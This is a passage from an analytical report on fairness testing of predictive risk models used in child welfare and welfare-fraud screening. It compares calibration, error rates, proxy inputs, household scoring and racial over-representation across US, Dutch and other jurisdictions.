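The count covers what is arithmetically possible, though, and a developer may not be able to achieve all of it. Bell and colleagues used known outcomes to search five real datasets for a fair set of people to select, but a working model has to choose before anyone knows the outcomes. Low base rates also made the search harder. For an exam in Ukrainian where about 7% of students had the outcome, and girls and boys differed by only six points, they found no fair selection of any size. Child welfare tools also predict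 rare events, so their developers should expect less room for a fair selection than Amsterdam had.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's output to satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together as closely as possible. In the paper's experiments, the method improved all three with little loss of performance.

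*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on every criterion in the list and still differ in some way it omits. For example, a tool's false positive rates might be equal across groups at a threshold of 18 but unequal at 15. The paper also shows that approximate fairness is possible, with some loss of predictive power.

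### How child welfare models score

Los Angeles County's model predicts whether a child under investigation will enter foster care within 24 months. Investigations in the top 10% get an "enhanced support" label, which calls for closer supervision of the caseworker. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, tested the model on 69,403 records held out from training. The first three columns below come from their report, and the last two follow from the equation.

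| Children | Base rate | Flags that were right | Placements flagged in advance | False positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 19.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| **White** | 12.9% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| **Hispanic** | 13.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| **Asian or Pacific Islander** | 8.0% | 67.7% | 38.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |

Flags were correct about equally often for the three largest groups. The developers describe this as good calibration, but a comparison at a single threshold is closer to a test of predictive parity. Their results table omits false positive rates. Among children who stayed out of foster care, Black children were 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as white children and nearly twice as likely as Hispanic children.

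Those false positive rates would pass a five-point tolerance, because the largest gap between the three groups is 4.2 points. When a tool flags only a tenth of cases, the false positive rates are all small, and so are the differences between them. Evaluators of such tools should report the ratio between groups' rates as well as the gap.

Whether the label counts against a family depends on what it leads to. If it brings useful services, Black families benefit most, since it reached nearly half of the Black children who later entered care and little more than a third of the Hispanic children. If it brings more intrusive supervision, Black families bear the most mistakes. The county also uses low scores. An addendum to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, started in July 2025, for flagging some low-scoring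 referrals that supervisors might close without a full investigation. Three offices flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations this way in five months. Because these flags can spare families a full investigation, a fairness check on the top 10% doesn't cover them. The county would need to compare how often low-risk families in each group are flagged.

AUC measures how well a model ranks children, but in the addendum, the developers also mistakenly interpret the model's AUC of 0.83 to mean that it classified 83% of test cases correctly. At the top-10% threshold, the model's accuracy was about 88%, only slightly higher than the 86% it would have achieved by flagging nobody.

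Allegheny County's first tool did worse on calibration. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) built a copy of it for *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. They did so after discovering that the original test had split siblings from the same referral between the training and test data, which made the tool look more accurate than it was. On 14,417 records not used for training, half of the Black children with the top score of 20 entered foster care, compared with 30% of the white children. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child who scored 18. At a proposed threshold of 16, the false positive rate was highest for mixed-race children.

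The county has since replaced that version, but the result shows a problem with calibration. The usual correction for miscalibration would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's. That is right if placement tracks danger equally well in both groups, but if courts and caseworkers remove Black children more readily, the correction would build their bias into the score.

A third model, described in *Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care* (Ahn, Gil and Putnam-Hornstein, 2021), used 28 years of California records to predict which children placed in care between the ages of 12 and 14 would leave by 18 without a permanent family. Flagging the 30% at highest risk identified half of the children who did, four to six years ahead, but 39% of the flags were wrong. The model satisfied calibration and predictive parity, but its error rates differed between Black and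 white youth. The false negative rate matters more than the false positive rate here because a flag is meant to bring help.

Putnam-Hornstein worked on all three models. Two of them passed or nearly passed the tests based on what a score means and failed the tests based on error rates, as the equation predicts whenever base rates differ. A model fitted to predict an outcome accurately often produces roughly calibrated scores even if its developers did not aim for fairness, so developers who report only calibration have used the test their tool was most likely to pass.

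### Calibration or equal error rates

Calibration is often the main fairness test, or the only one, because staff need a score to mean the same risk for every racial group. If a 15 means a 20% risk for one group and a 30% risk for another, a screener who knows this has a reason to treat two families with the same score differently because of their race. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point, and Chouldechova and colleagues add that a tool meant to inform staff, rather than decide for them, must give information that is equally meaningful for everyone.

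But a calibrated score can be very unfair. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 families, 200 have a 40% risk and 800 have a 10% risk, and an agency investigates anyone above 15%. A detailed model flags the 200, and 120 of those flags are wrong. If the agency instead gives every family the group's average risk, 16%, the score is still perfectly calibrated, because 16% of the families with that score go on to have the outcome. But the agency now investigates all 1,000 families, and the wrong flags rise from 120 to 840. If it keeps the detailed model for another group, calibration won't reveal the difference in treatment, although false positive rates will. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that people can manipulate scores in this way, and conclude that calibration matters but can't be the only test.

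The argument for equal error rates is based on what happens to the people investigated. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a fixed penalty, innocent members of the group with the higher false positive rate bear an average extra penalty equal to the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If an investigation in Amsterdam delayed a payment by three weeks, the first model's 18-point gap would mean that, among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants waited nearly four days longer on average than Dutch ones. Flags on non-Dutch people are more often right overall, but that does not help these applicants. Chouldechova limits the argument to ratings that bring a penalty, excluding those that bring help.

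There are good objections to this measure as well. A group with a higher base rate usually has more members at middling risk, just above the threshold, and some of them will not have the outcome. Its false positive rate will then be higher even if the agency applies the same threshold to everyone and every score is accurate. Equalising the rates could require a separate threshold for each group, so that two families with the same risk are treated differently because of race or nationality. In the Netherlands this would conflict with the law. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the country's human rights institute, explains that, with a few exceptions, protected characteristics may not be an explicit factor in decisions covered by the discrimination ban.

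An agency could also equalise the rates by making them worse for one group. Amsterdam could have closed its gap by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants, without benefiting anyone else.

A group's false positive rate can also fall because people make more baseless reports about it. In the earlier example of 1,000 neglect referrals, the tool wrongly flagged 160 of the 946 that led to no removal, or 17%. If neighbours made 500 more baseless calls about the same group and the tool flagged none of them, the rate would drop to 11%. The tool would look fairer to the group even though more of its families had been reported to the agency.

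A further objection applies to child welfare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a flag that doesn't lead to foster care may still have led to a justified investigation, because removal isn't the only reason to visit a family. This weakens the claim that every false positive is an injustice, but it doesn't explain why one group should have more of them. An agency that relies on this argument should check whether, among wrongly flagged families, its investigations find a need for help as often in Black families as in white families.

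For a flag that triggers an investigation, the case for looking at false positive rates seems stronger, because a wrongly flagged family bears the harm and has no say in the threshold. The agency still needs to check calibration to find out whether a gap comes from scores that mean different things for each group or from different base rates. If a large gap remains after that check, the agency has to justify it by what the investigations achieve. Dutch law has a similar structure. According to Weerts, a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary, which includes showing that no less intrusive method would work. Fairness measures overlap with parts of that test but do not replace a court's judgement.

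The legal test compares people "in a comparable situation", and the denominator of each fairness measure defines who those people are. Statistical parity compares all applicants, predictive parity compares everyone flagged, and the false positive rate compares everyone who had nothing to investigate. Comparing all applicants is the hardest to defend when base rates really differ, but the base rates may themselves result from unequal scrutiny. One compromise is to compare a group's share of flags with its share of known cases. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) cites a model for which Māori children were 69% of the top-scoring 5% but 61% of the children known to have been maltreated by age two. Relative to known cases, the model therefore flagged Māori children about 1.4 times as often as other children.

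### Why Amsterdam chose false positive share

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. An investigation can delay a payment and involve an unannounced home visit. More than half of investigations into applications find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

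The city considered comparing the share of flags that were wrong, but rejected this measure because it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and left out the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The first model favoured non-Dutch applicants on that measure, but on the one the city chose, they were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model as a result, but different gaps between groups then appeared on live applications.

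False positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. An office can calculate it by counting the applicants and following up on the flags to see which were wrong. The false positive rate also depends on the truth about people the tool didn't flag, so the office would have to investigate at least a sample of them.

The drawback is that equalizing the burden across groups can still leave honest applicants in one group with a heavier burden. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. A group with a higher base rate can therefore pass the city's test while its honest members remain a third more likely to face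 an investigation.

The measure also leaves out some of the people the city meant to protect. The city counted a flag as correct if the application was worth investigating, even if investigators found nothing wrong. An honest applicant with confusing paperwork could have to hand over bank statements and wait for the money before being cleared, and the city would still record a true positive.

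## Testing the score in the form that staff see and act on

The developers of Allegheny County's tool mostly reported its accuracy for individual children, but the screener who handles a referral sees one result for the whole household, which may be a label with no number. Even a sound test of the children's scores can therefore measure something that screeners don't act on.

Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tested the tool in both forms in a 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*. The county gave them de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. They scored the old referrals with the version in use in July 2021 and applied the county's later display rules. They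 also retrained the model with some inputs left out.

The results are estimates of what the tool would have shown, because the county did not yet have it when these referrals came in. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who carried out the audit, say so in a public summary. They asked the county twice for comments on their paper and had received none when they published it.

### One result for three children

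The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The county has marked the five-year-old as the alleged victim. A screener could see this family's risk presented in at least four ways.

| Display | What the screener sees | What the screener can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Each child's score** | 5, 10 and 18 | Why the scores differ |
| **Alleged victim's score** | 5 | That another child scored 18 |
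| **Highest score** | 18 | Which child scored 18, and that the others scored much lower |
| **Label** | "High-risk protocol" | Any child's score |

Under the county's rules, this family gets the label, and the software defaults to a decision to investigate. The family would still get the label if the eldest were 17, because the score can come from one child and the qualifying age (under 16) from another.

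County staff have to assess every child on a referral, and the developers called the marking of alleged victims "somewhat arbitrary". These are reasonable objections to showing only the alleged victim's score, but they support showing all three scores, not hiding two. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives a practical reason to show them. Supervisors often overrode the high-risk default because many of the children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. The department replies that these children have long histories and a raised risk of serious injury, including self-harm. A screener who sees only a label might look for danger to the five-year-old and miss that the label is due to the teenager.

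Taking the highest score in a household also raises the share of families flagged. Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of them. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one child in a household of n children scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15% for one child, 28% for two and 39% for three. Siblings share parents and records, so their scores tend to be similar and the increase is smaller. Even so, 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol in Allegheny County's 2019 methodology report.

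When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates, except for 1 and 20. Scoring by household raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households. 33% of Black households would have been labeled "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households.

The number of children in a household did not account for the gap, even though larger families have more chances to include a high-scoring child. Black households received higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. However, the auditors didn't know how many adults lived in each home. They also followed the county in counting a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black, which makes a large mixed household more likely to be counted as Black.

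The gap violates statistical parity, but it doesn't show that the extra labels were wrong. The auditors refused to judge fairness, partly because they did not accept removal as the correct answer for counting errors.

The auditors checked whether the display affected the tool's measured performance, using six combinations of scores and outcomes. The developers' usual method, which compares each child's score with that child's outcome, often gave the best results. Household displays sometimes produced worse rankings, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The auditors also tested how well the model ranked children from one racial group against children from the other, since a screener deals with both. The model did much worse on that test for Black people under every display.

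Scores near the ends of the scale matter most if staff ignore the rest. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones, but were still unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. Raising a household's score from 9 to 12 may therefore make little difference, but raising it from 17 to 18 replaces the number with a label and changes the default decision.

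### Records that stand in for race and poverty

Allegheny's developers left race out of the model because it did not make the scores more accurate, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some of the remaining inputs are correlated with race. The auditors counted how many referred households had at least one member with each kind of record.

| Record, at any time in the past | Black households | Non-Black households |
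|---|---|---|
| **Juvenile probation** | 27% | 9% |
| **County jail** | 65% | 40% |
| **Public benefits** | 97% | 80% |

Probation records show the largest racial disparity of these, with Black households making up 69% of the households that had one. The shares of Black and non-Black households with a benefits record look closer, but non-Black households were nearly seven times as likely to have none (20% against 3%). If a model treats having no such record as a sign of safety, few Black families can gain from it.

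The county dropped benefits records from the second version of the tool because the data had changed, so those records can't explain the 33% and 20% figures. According to the department, in the first version, which did use them, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive benefits.

Records of mental health and addiction treatment show more directly how using a public service can raise a score. The auditors found people in the data who matched on every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. A parent who pays for private treatment would probably have no such record, so two parents with the same illness could get different scores because one has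 more money.

New York City's model has 279 inputs, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*. They include the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls about a child. The model does not use race, but it uses the family's borough, community district and zoning area. The agency's technical audit, which The Markup obtained through a records request, lists geography among the "partial proxies for race".

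A hypothetical model adds four points to a family's score for living in District X and none for living in District Y. Of the 100 referred families in each district, 80 are Black in District X and 20 are Black in District Y. Black families get an average of 3.2 points for their address and other families get 0.8, although race is not one of the model's inputs. The difference might reflect real danger in District X or closer surveillance there.

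The agency says that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias and that it checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. Its audit found that the model was better than earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one, at identifying past cases that ended in harm. That is a good reason to prefer the model to the old criteria, but it doesn't show that the model needs geographic inputs. The agency could retrain the model without them and compare the two versions' accuracy and the families each selects.

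New York's reviewers don't see the score, so staff act on a family's place on the review list. A senior specialist may then meet the investigators and direct them to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers, without the family learning that a model selected its case. The comparison should therefore cover the families on that list and what the reviewers ask investigators to do.

### Nationality, language and motherhood

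Two Dutch cases show why deleting a sensitive input may not be enough. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) links the scandal to a fraud system used from 2013 to 2020. Its data included people's nationality, donations to mosques and whether they had a "non-Western appearance". Anyone with access to the list of data fields would have seen the problem.

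Rotterdam's model for welfare fraud, in use from about 2018 to 2021, was harder to judge from its inputs. The consulting firm Accenture built it, and the city investigated the roughly 10% of recipients with the highest scores. Its 315 inputs included spoken Dutch and the number of days since the city had required someone to learn the language. These inputs can identify many migrants without using nationality. Other inputs covered the length of a person's relationship, the number of children and caseworkers' opinions of how well someone coped with setbacks.

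In 2021 the city removed sex and several language and health inputs. It kept a mother's age at the birth of her first child, which was more important to the model than sex had been (11.2 against 9.9, on a scale where age scored 100). The city calculated this input only for mothers, so the model could still use it to distinguish many women from men. Importance doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score. But when journalists tested the model, a financially struggling non-Dutch mother was among the highest-risk profiles, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised the score further.

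Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted the danger before launch by reading the model's inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. This is a sensible first check because it needs few resources and no outcome data. It can identify a suspicious input, but only a test of the model can show how many people that input affects. According to Rotterdam's own audit documents, the model was little more accurate than random selection, which was a more basic reason to doubt it.

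### Records that never expire

Some of Allegheny's inputs, which the ACLU team calls "ever-in" features, record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent jailed briefly 20 years ago still counts as having been in jail, even if the case ended without a conviction. By contrast, the county has to delete reports of suspected maltreatment after a set time. It keeps an unfounded report for one year and 120 days, after which the tool can no longer use it.

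Household scoring gives permanent records more influence, because each additional person adds another chance of an old jail or probation record. Among referrals listing five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households. Retraining the tool without the "ever-in" inputs reduced that gap from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so about nine-tenths of it remained.

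A model can still account for recent events without these inputs. Allegheny's second version also counted the months a parent or alleged perpetrator had spent in jail during recent years, and those counts fall to zero with time. A developer can also design the model to reward improvement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, did this for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to predict whether inmates will return to prison.

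RisCanvi has 20 inputs that an inmate can't change, such as age at first offence, and 23 that can change, such as education. Singh and Castillo constrained their new models so that progress in rehabilitation could only lower the predicted risk. The models were more accurate than the one in use and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups. Singh and Castillo also had 17 times as much training data, so the constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent a large one.

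### The case for using more data

Allegheny linked so many records because screeners already had access to them but couldn't review them all. A typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process. Before the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigated led to foster care within two years. Staff also turned away one in four of the children whom the model later rated as highest risk. Half of the highest-risk children they did investigate entered foster care.

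The county also compares the model with the manual tools used elsewhere, which have to be short enough for a worker to complete and often include subjective questions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study in which 74.9% of the 7% of children a predictive model rated riskiest entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen with a manual tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were among the study's researchers, and foster care is the kind of outcome such models are trained to predict, but the difference is large. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations of abuse (33.0% against 12.8%).

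These results support using records systematically, but not necessarily using every available record. The county's linked data also cover some families much better than others. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals received no score because the county held nothing beyond basic details such as age and address. While the first version was in use, staff investigated 23% of unscored referrals and 31% of those with low scores. The families may have differed in other ways, but these figures give no sign that having no public record put families at a disadvantage.

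More inputs also create more opportunities for error. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, many of them slight variations on each other. When staff found a mistake in one, they had to find and correct every related calculation separately. Changes in how the county classified behavioural health diagnoses made some inputs suddenly more or less common than in the training data, and the developers later removed most of those inputs. The county concluded that it is better to choose variables more selectively from the start.

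### Choosing among equally accurate models

The strongest evidence against some of Allegheny's inputs is that they barely improved the model's ranking of children. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks children, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of 1,000 pairs of one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it would rank two fewer correctly. Leaving out the "ever-in" inputs lowered the AUC by the same amount, and leaving out those inputs, the probation records and the behavioural health records together lowered it by less than 0.01.

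Removing probation records had a larger effect on the families concerned, as the share of households with a probation history that the model labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. AUC may not reflect this because it averages over the whole ranking, while the label depends on which scores cross one threshold. Before concluding that removing an input is harmless, an agency should therefore check both AUC and how many children who later entered care lose their high-risk label.

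Researchers call the existence of several similarly accurate models "model multiplicity". Allegheny's developers encountered it when they compared four methods for the second version. LASSO, a form of regression that drops inputs that add little, performed about as well as random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. Logistic regression did clearly worse, with an AUC of 0.640.

| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
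|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| **Referrals labelled high risk** | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| **Labelled referrals that led to a removal** | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| **Referrals leading to a removal that got the label** | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| **Black share of children labelled high risk** | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

The differences in AUC are well within the margin of error, about 0.012 either way for each model. Yet in 10,000 referrals, XGBoost would label 240 more as high risk than LASSO would, and catch a somewhat larger share of those that lead to a removal. The developers chose LASSO partly because it was easier to maintain and partly because being labelled high risk raised the chance of removal by a similar factor for Black and non-Black children.

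Those reasons are sensible but not purely technical, because someone had to decide how much weight to give to ease of maintenance, extra investigations, missed removals and racial differences. When accuracy can't settle the choice between models, it becomes a policy decision, and the people accountable for the agency's policy should make it openly. They can't do that if developers show them only the model they chose.

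*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that US civil rights law should require organisations to look for alternatives before using a model in areas such as employment, housing and credit. An organisation can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one has a less unequal effect. Critics object that the search might never end, because another attempt could always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule under which developers keep training models until the expected reduction in disparity is too small to justify another attempt. An agency would still have to decide how large a reduction justifies continuing.

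Multiplicity also creates a problem for individual families, since one model might give a household 17 and an equally accurate one might give it 18. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement among their prison models than the theoretical worst case allows. When the models disagreed, they proposed giving each inmate the lowest risk predicted by any model. By contrast, Allegheny's display gives a household the highest score of any child in it. Using the lowest prediction for each child would spare some families an investigation, but a child could be harmed if that prediction was too low.

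## Measuring over-representation and finding where it arises

The tests so far compare families already in an agency's records because they applied for a benefit or because someone reported a child. A tool can treat these families alike even when one group makes up a much larger share of the caseload than of the population. Two measures describe this over-representation.

The disproportionality index is a group's share of the people in the system divided by its share of a comparison population. If Black children are 10% of a county's children and 25% of the children its agency investigates, the index is 2.5. The disparity ratio is one group's rate of involvement divided by another's. If the agency investigates 60 in every 1,000 Black children and 20 in every 1,000 white children, the ratio is 3.

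Both examples describe the same county. When a population has only two groups, one measure follows from the other. If q is a group's share of the population and r is the disparity ratio, then:

**Index = r ÷ (q × r + 1 − q)**

With q at 0.1 and r at 3, this gives 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5. The index can't exceed 1 ÷ q, the value it reaches when everyone in the system belongs to the group. A group that makes up half of the population can't have an index above 2, so ranking places by their indexes is misleading when the group's share of the population differs between them. The ratio has no upper limit, but it depends on which group serves as the reference.

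### A tool that passes every formula

The hypothetical county has 90,000 white and 10,000 Black children. Callers refer 5% of the white children and 15% of the Black children. In each group, 20% of the referred children have the target outcome. The tool flags 80% of the referred children who have the outcome and 30% of those who don't, and the agency investigates every flagged child.

| | White | Black |
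|---|---|---|
| **Children in the county** | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| **Referred** | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| **Referred, with the target outcome** | 900 | 300 |
| **Correctly flagged** | 720 | 240 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 1,080 | 360 |
| **Investigated** | 1,800 | 600 |

The tool flags 40% of referred children in each group, and 40% of those flags are correct in each group. The false positive rate is 30% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups, so statistical parity, predictive parity and equalised odds all hold exactly. The tool also passes Amsterdam's test, because wrongly flagged children make up 24% of referred children in each group. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because the base rates among referred children are equal.

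The picture changes when the same investigations are set against all the children in the county.

| Per 1,000 children in the county | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigated** | 20 | 60 |
| **Wrongly investigated** | 12 | 36 |
| **Correctly investigated** | 8 | 24 |
| **Missed, despite having the target outcome** | 2 | 6 |

A Black child is three times as likely as a white child to go through a needless investigation. This gap came from callers, who were three times as likely to refer a Black child, and the tool left it unchanged by screening in referred children of both groups at the same rate. Ratios at successive stages multiply, so a referral ratio of 3 and a screening ratio of 1 give an overall ratio of 3. If investigators then removed 10% of the Black children they investigated and 6.7% of the white children, that stage would have a ratio of 1.5, and the overall ratio for removal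 would be 4.5.

Whether the gap is unjust depends on why callers made those referrals. Equal base rates suggest that the referrals were equally well founded across groups, because careless reporting would normally bring in more children without the outcome. But if the target outcome is removal, and courts remove Black children more readily, equal removal rates could hide weaker referrals of Black children.

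### Choosing the comparison population

Suppose 10,000 of the county's white children and 2,500 of its Black children are poor. At the removal rates above, investigators remove 120 white and 60 Black children, so a third of the removed children are Black. The index then depends heavily on the comparison population.

| Comparison population | Black share of it | Index for investigations | Index for removals |
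|---|---|---|---|
| **All children** | 10% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| **Poor children** | 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| **Referred children** | 25% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| **Investigated children** | 25% | Not applicable | 1.3 |

Comparing with all children measures the burden on Black families as a whole, without assuming anything about how many children need help. Comparing with poor children uses poverty as a proxy for need, and researchers dispute whether it is a good one. Comparing with referred children isolates what screening adds, but it can't detect bias in who gets reported. An agency that publishes only a ratio of 1.0 among referred children has shown that its screeners didn't widen the gap, but not how large the gap was before screening.

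### Black children in the United States

National figures suggest that most of the gap between Black and white children already exists by the time an agency investigates. Every row below uses all children of the same race as the denominator.

| | Black | White | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigated at least once by age 18** | 53% | 28% | 1.9 |
| **Confirmed victims in 2022, per 1,000** | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
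| **Entered foster care in fiscal 2025, per 1,000** | 3.87 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
| **In foster care on 30 September 2025, per 1,000** | 7.35 | 3.50 | 2.1 |

The first row comes from research cited in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), and the second from a federal table, *FAM7.A Child maltreatment*. The foster care rates are preliminary figures from *The AFCARS Dashboard*, where the Children's Bureau compiles the records that states send to the federal government.

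The last ratio is higher partly because Black children stay in care longer. A single-day count reflects both decisions to remove children and decisions about when to send them home, so an evaluator of a screening tool should look at entries into care. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Child Welfare and Foster Care Statistics* reports that Black children made up 23% of entries in 2024 and 14% of all children, an index of about 1.6. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) reports that they made up nearly the same share of confirmed victims that year, 22.7%.

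New York City's figures look different. In *Racism at Every Stage*, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a civil rights group, compared the city's data for fiscal 2022 with its population of all ages, which was 23% Black. If Black people make up a different share of the city's children, indexes based on the child population would differ from these.

| Stage in New York City | Black share | Index against all residents |
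|---|---|---|
| **Children in reports to the state hotline** | 38% | 1.7 |
| **Parents in neglect or abuse cases filed in court** | 41% | 1.8 |
| **Children removed before a court order** | 52% | 2.3 |

These indexes are lower than the ratios The Markup reports for the city, where agencies receive reports about Black families at seven times the rate for white families, and Black families are 13 times as likely to have a child removed. The indexes are lower because they compare Black families with a population that includes other over-represented groups. Latino residents, for example, are 29% of the population and 39% of the parents taken to court, while white parents are 6% of those taken to court. Dividing 13 by 7 gives 1.9, so a reported Black family is nearly twice as likely as a reported white family to lose a child. The city's agency attributes the disparities mostly to the reports it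 receives, but those reports can't explain the gap in removals among reported families unless the ones about Black families are more serious.

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents and about half of its referrals, which gives an index of 3.7 and a ratio of 6.4 between Black residents and everyone else. The comparison is rough because it sets referrals, which include repeat reports about the same family, against residents of all ages.

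Screening added to the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the county had its tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child than one about a white child, a difference that later shrank. If staff screened in 49.5% of referrals about Black children and 38.5% of those about white children, the Black share would rise from 50% of referrals to 56% of investigations. Most of the over-representation would still come from differences in who gets reported.

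### Indigenous children

American Indian and Alaska Native children entered US foster care at a rate of 6.81 per 1,000 in fiscal 2025, 3.3 times the white rate, according to the Children's Bureau. On 30 September, 13.36 per 1,000 were in care, 3.8 times the white rate. These figures leave out children recorded as Hispanic or as having two or more races, including those with Native ancestry.

Much of the gap for Native children seems to arise after an investigation. *Child Maltreatment 2023* gives their rate of confirmed maltreatment as 13.8 per 1,000, not far above the 11.9 for Black children. But dividing the 2025 rates of entry into care by those rates gives about 49 entries for every 100 confirmed Native victims and 33 for every 100 confirmed Black victims. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some children enter care without a confirmed report. Still, an evaluator who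 checked only screening could easily miss such a gap.

Over-representation is even greater in Canada and Australia. Canada's 2021 census counted children under 15 in private homes, which leaves out group homes. The Australian figures cover children in out-of-home care, and the New Zealand figures cover children in state care. Both are rounded from official counts for about 2023. The ratios compare Indigenous children with all other children.

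| | Share of all children | Share of children in care | Index | Highest possible index | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada (Indigenous)** | 7.7% | 53.8% | 7.0 | 13 | 14 |
| **Australia (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander)** | About 6% | About 43% | About 7 | About 17 | About 12 |
| **New Zealand (Māori)** | About 27% | About 67% | About 2.5 | About 3.7 | About 5.5 |

New Zealand's index is low compared with the other two, but it could not go much above 3.7 because Māori make up such a large share of the country's children.

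### Need or bias

Researchers agree that US agencies investigate Black children more often, but disagree about why. *Racial Bias in Child Protection* (Drake, Jolley and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the best way to narrow the gap is to reduce the risks that Black families face. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (Drake, Jones and colleagues, 2023) revisited the question using national data from 2005 to 2019. Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build Allegheny's tool, co-authored the 2023 paper.

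The researchers reasoned that if callers over-report Black children, the racial gap in reports should be larger than the gaps in harms that other institutions record. They found that it was generally smaller. The Black–white ratio was below 2 for reports, but ranged from 2 to about 3 for child poverty, single-parent families, teenage births and adults without a high school degree. The ratios for infant deaths, homicide and very low birthweight were also higher than the ratio for reports, while the ratio for accidental deaths was about the same.

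Among children reported to an agency in 2017, the odds that the agency would substantiate the report were 18% lower for Black children than for white children, and the odds of foster care were 22% lower. These figures are adjusted for the child's age and sex, the type of maltreatment, who made the report and the typical income of the child's racial group in the county. Ten years earlier, the adjusted odds of foster care were 21% higher for Black children.

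The comparison with infant deaths is hard to dismiss, because a caseworker's prejudice doesn't affect whether a death is recorded. But it compares averages, so the overall ratio could look reasonable even if callers reported too many safe Black families and too few dangerous ones. The lower odds after a report are weaker evidence, because over-reporting could also produce them. If callers report Black families with less reason, investigators will confirm a smaller share of those reports.

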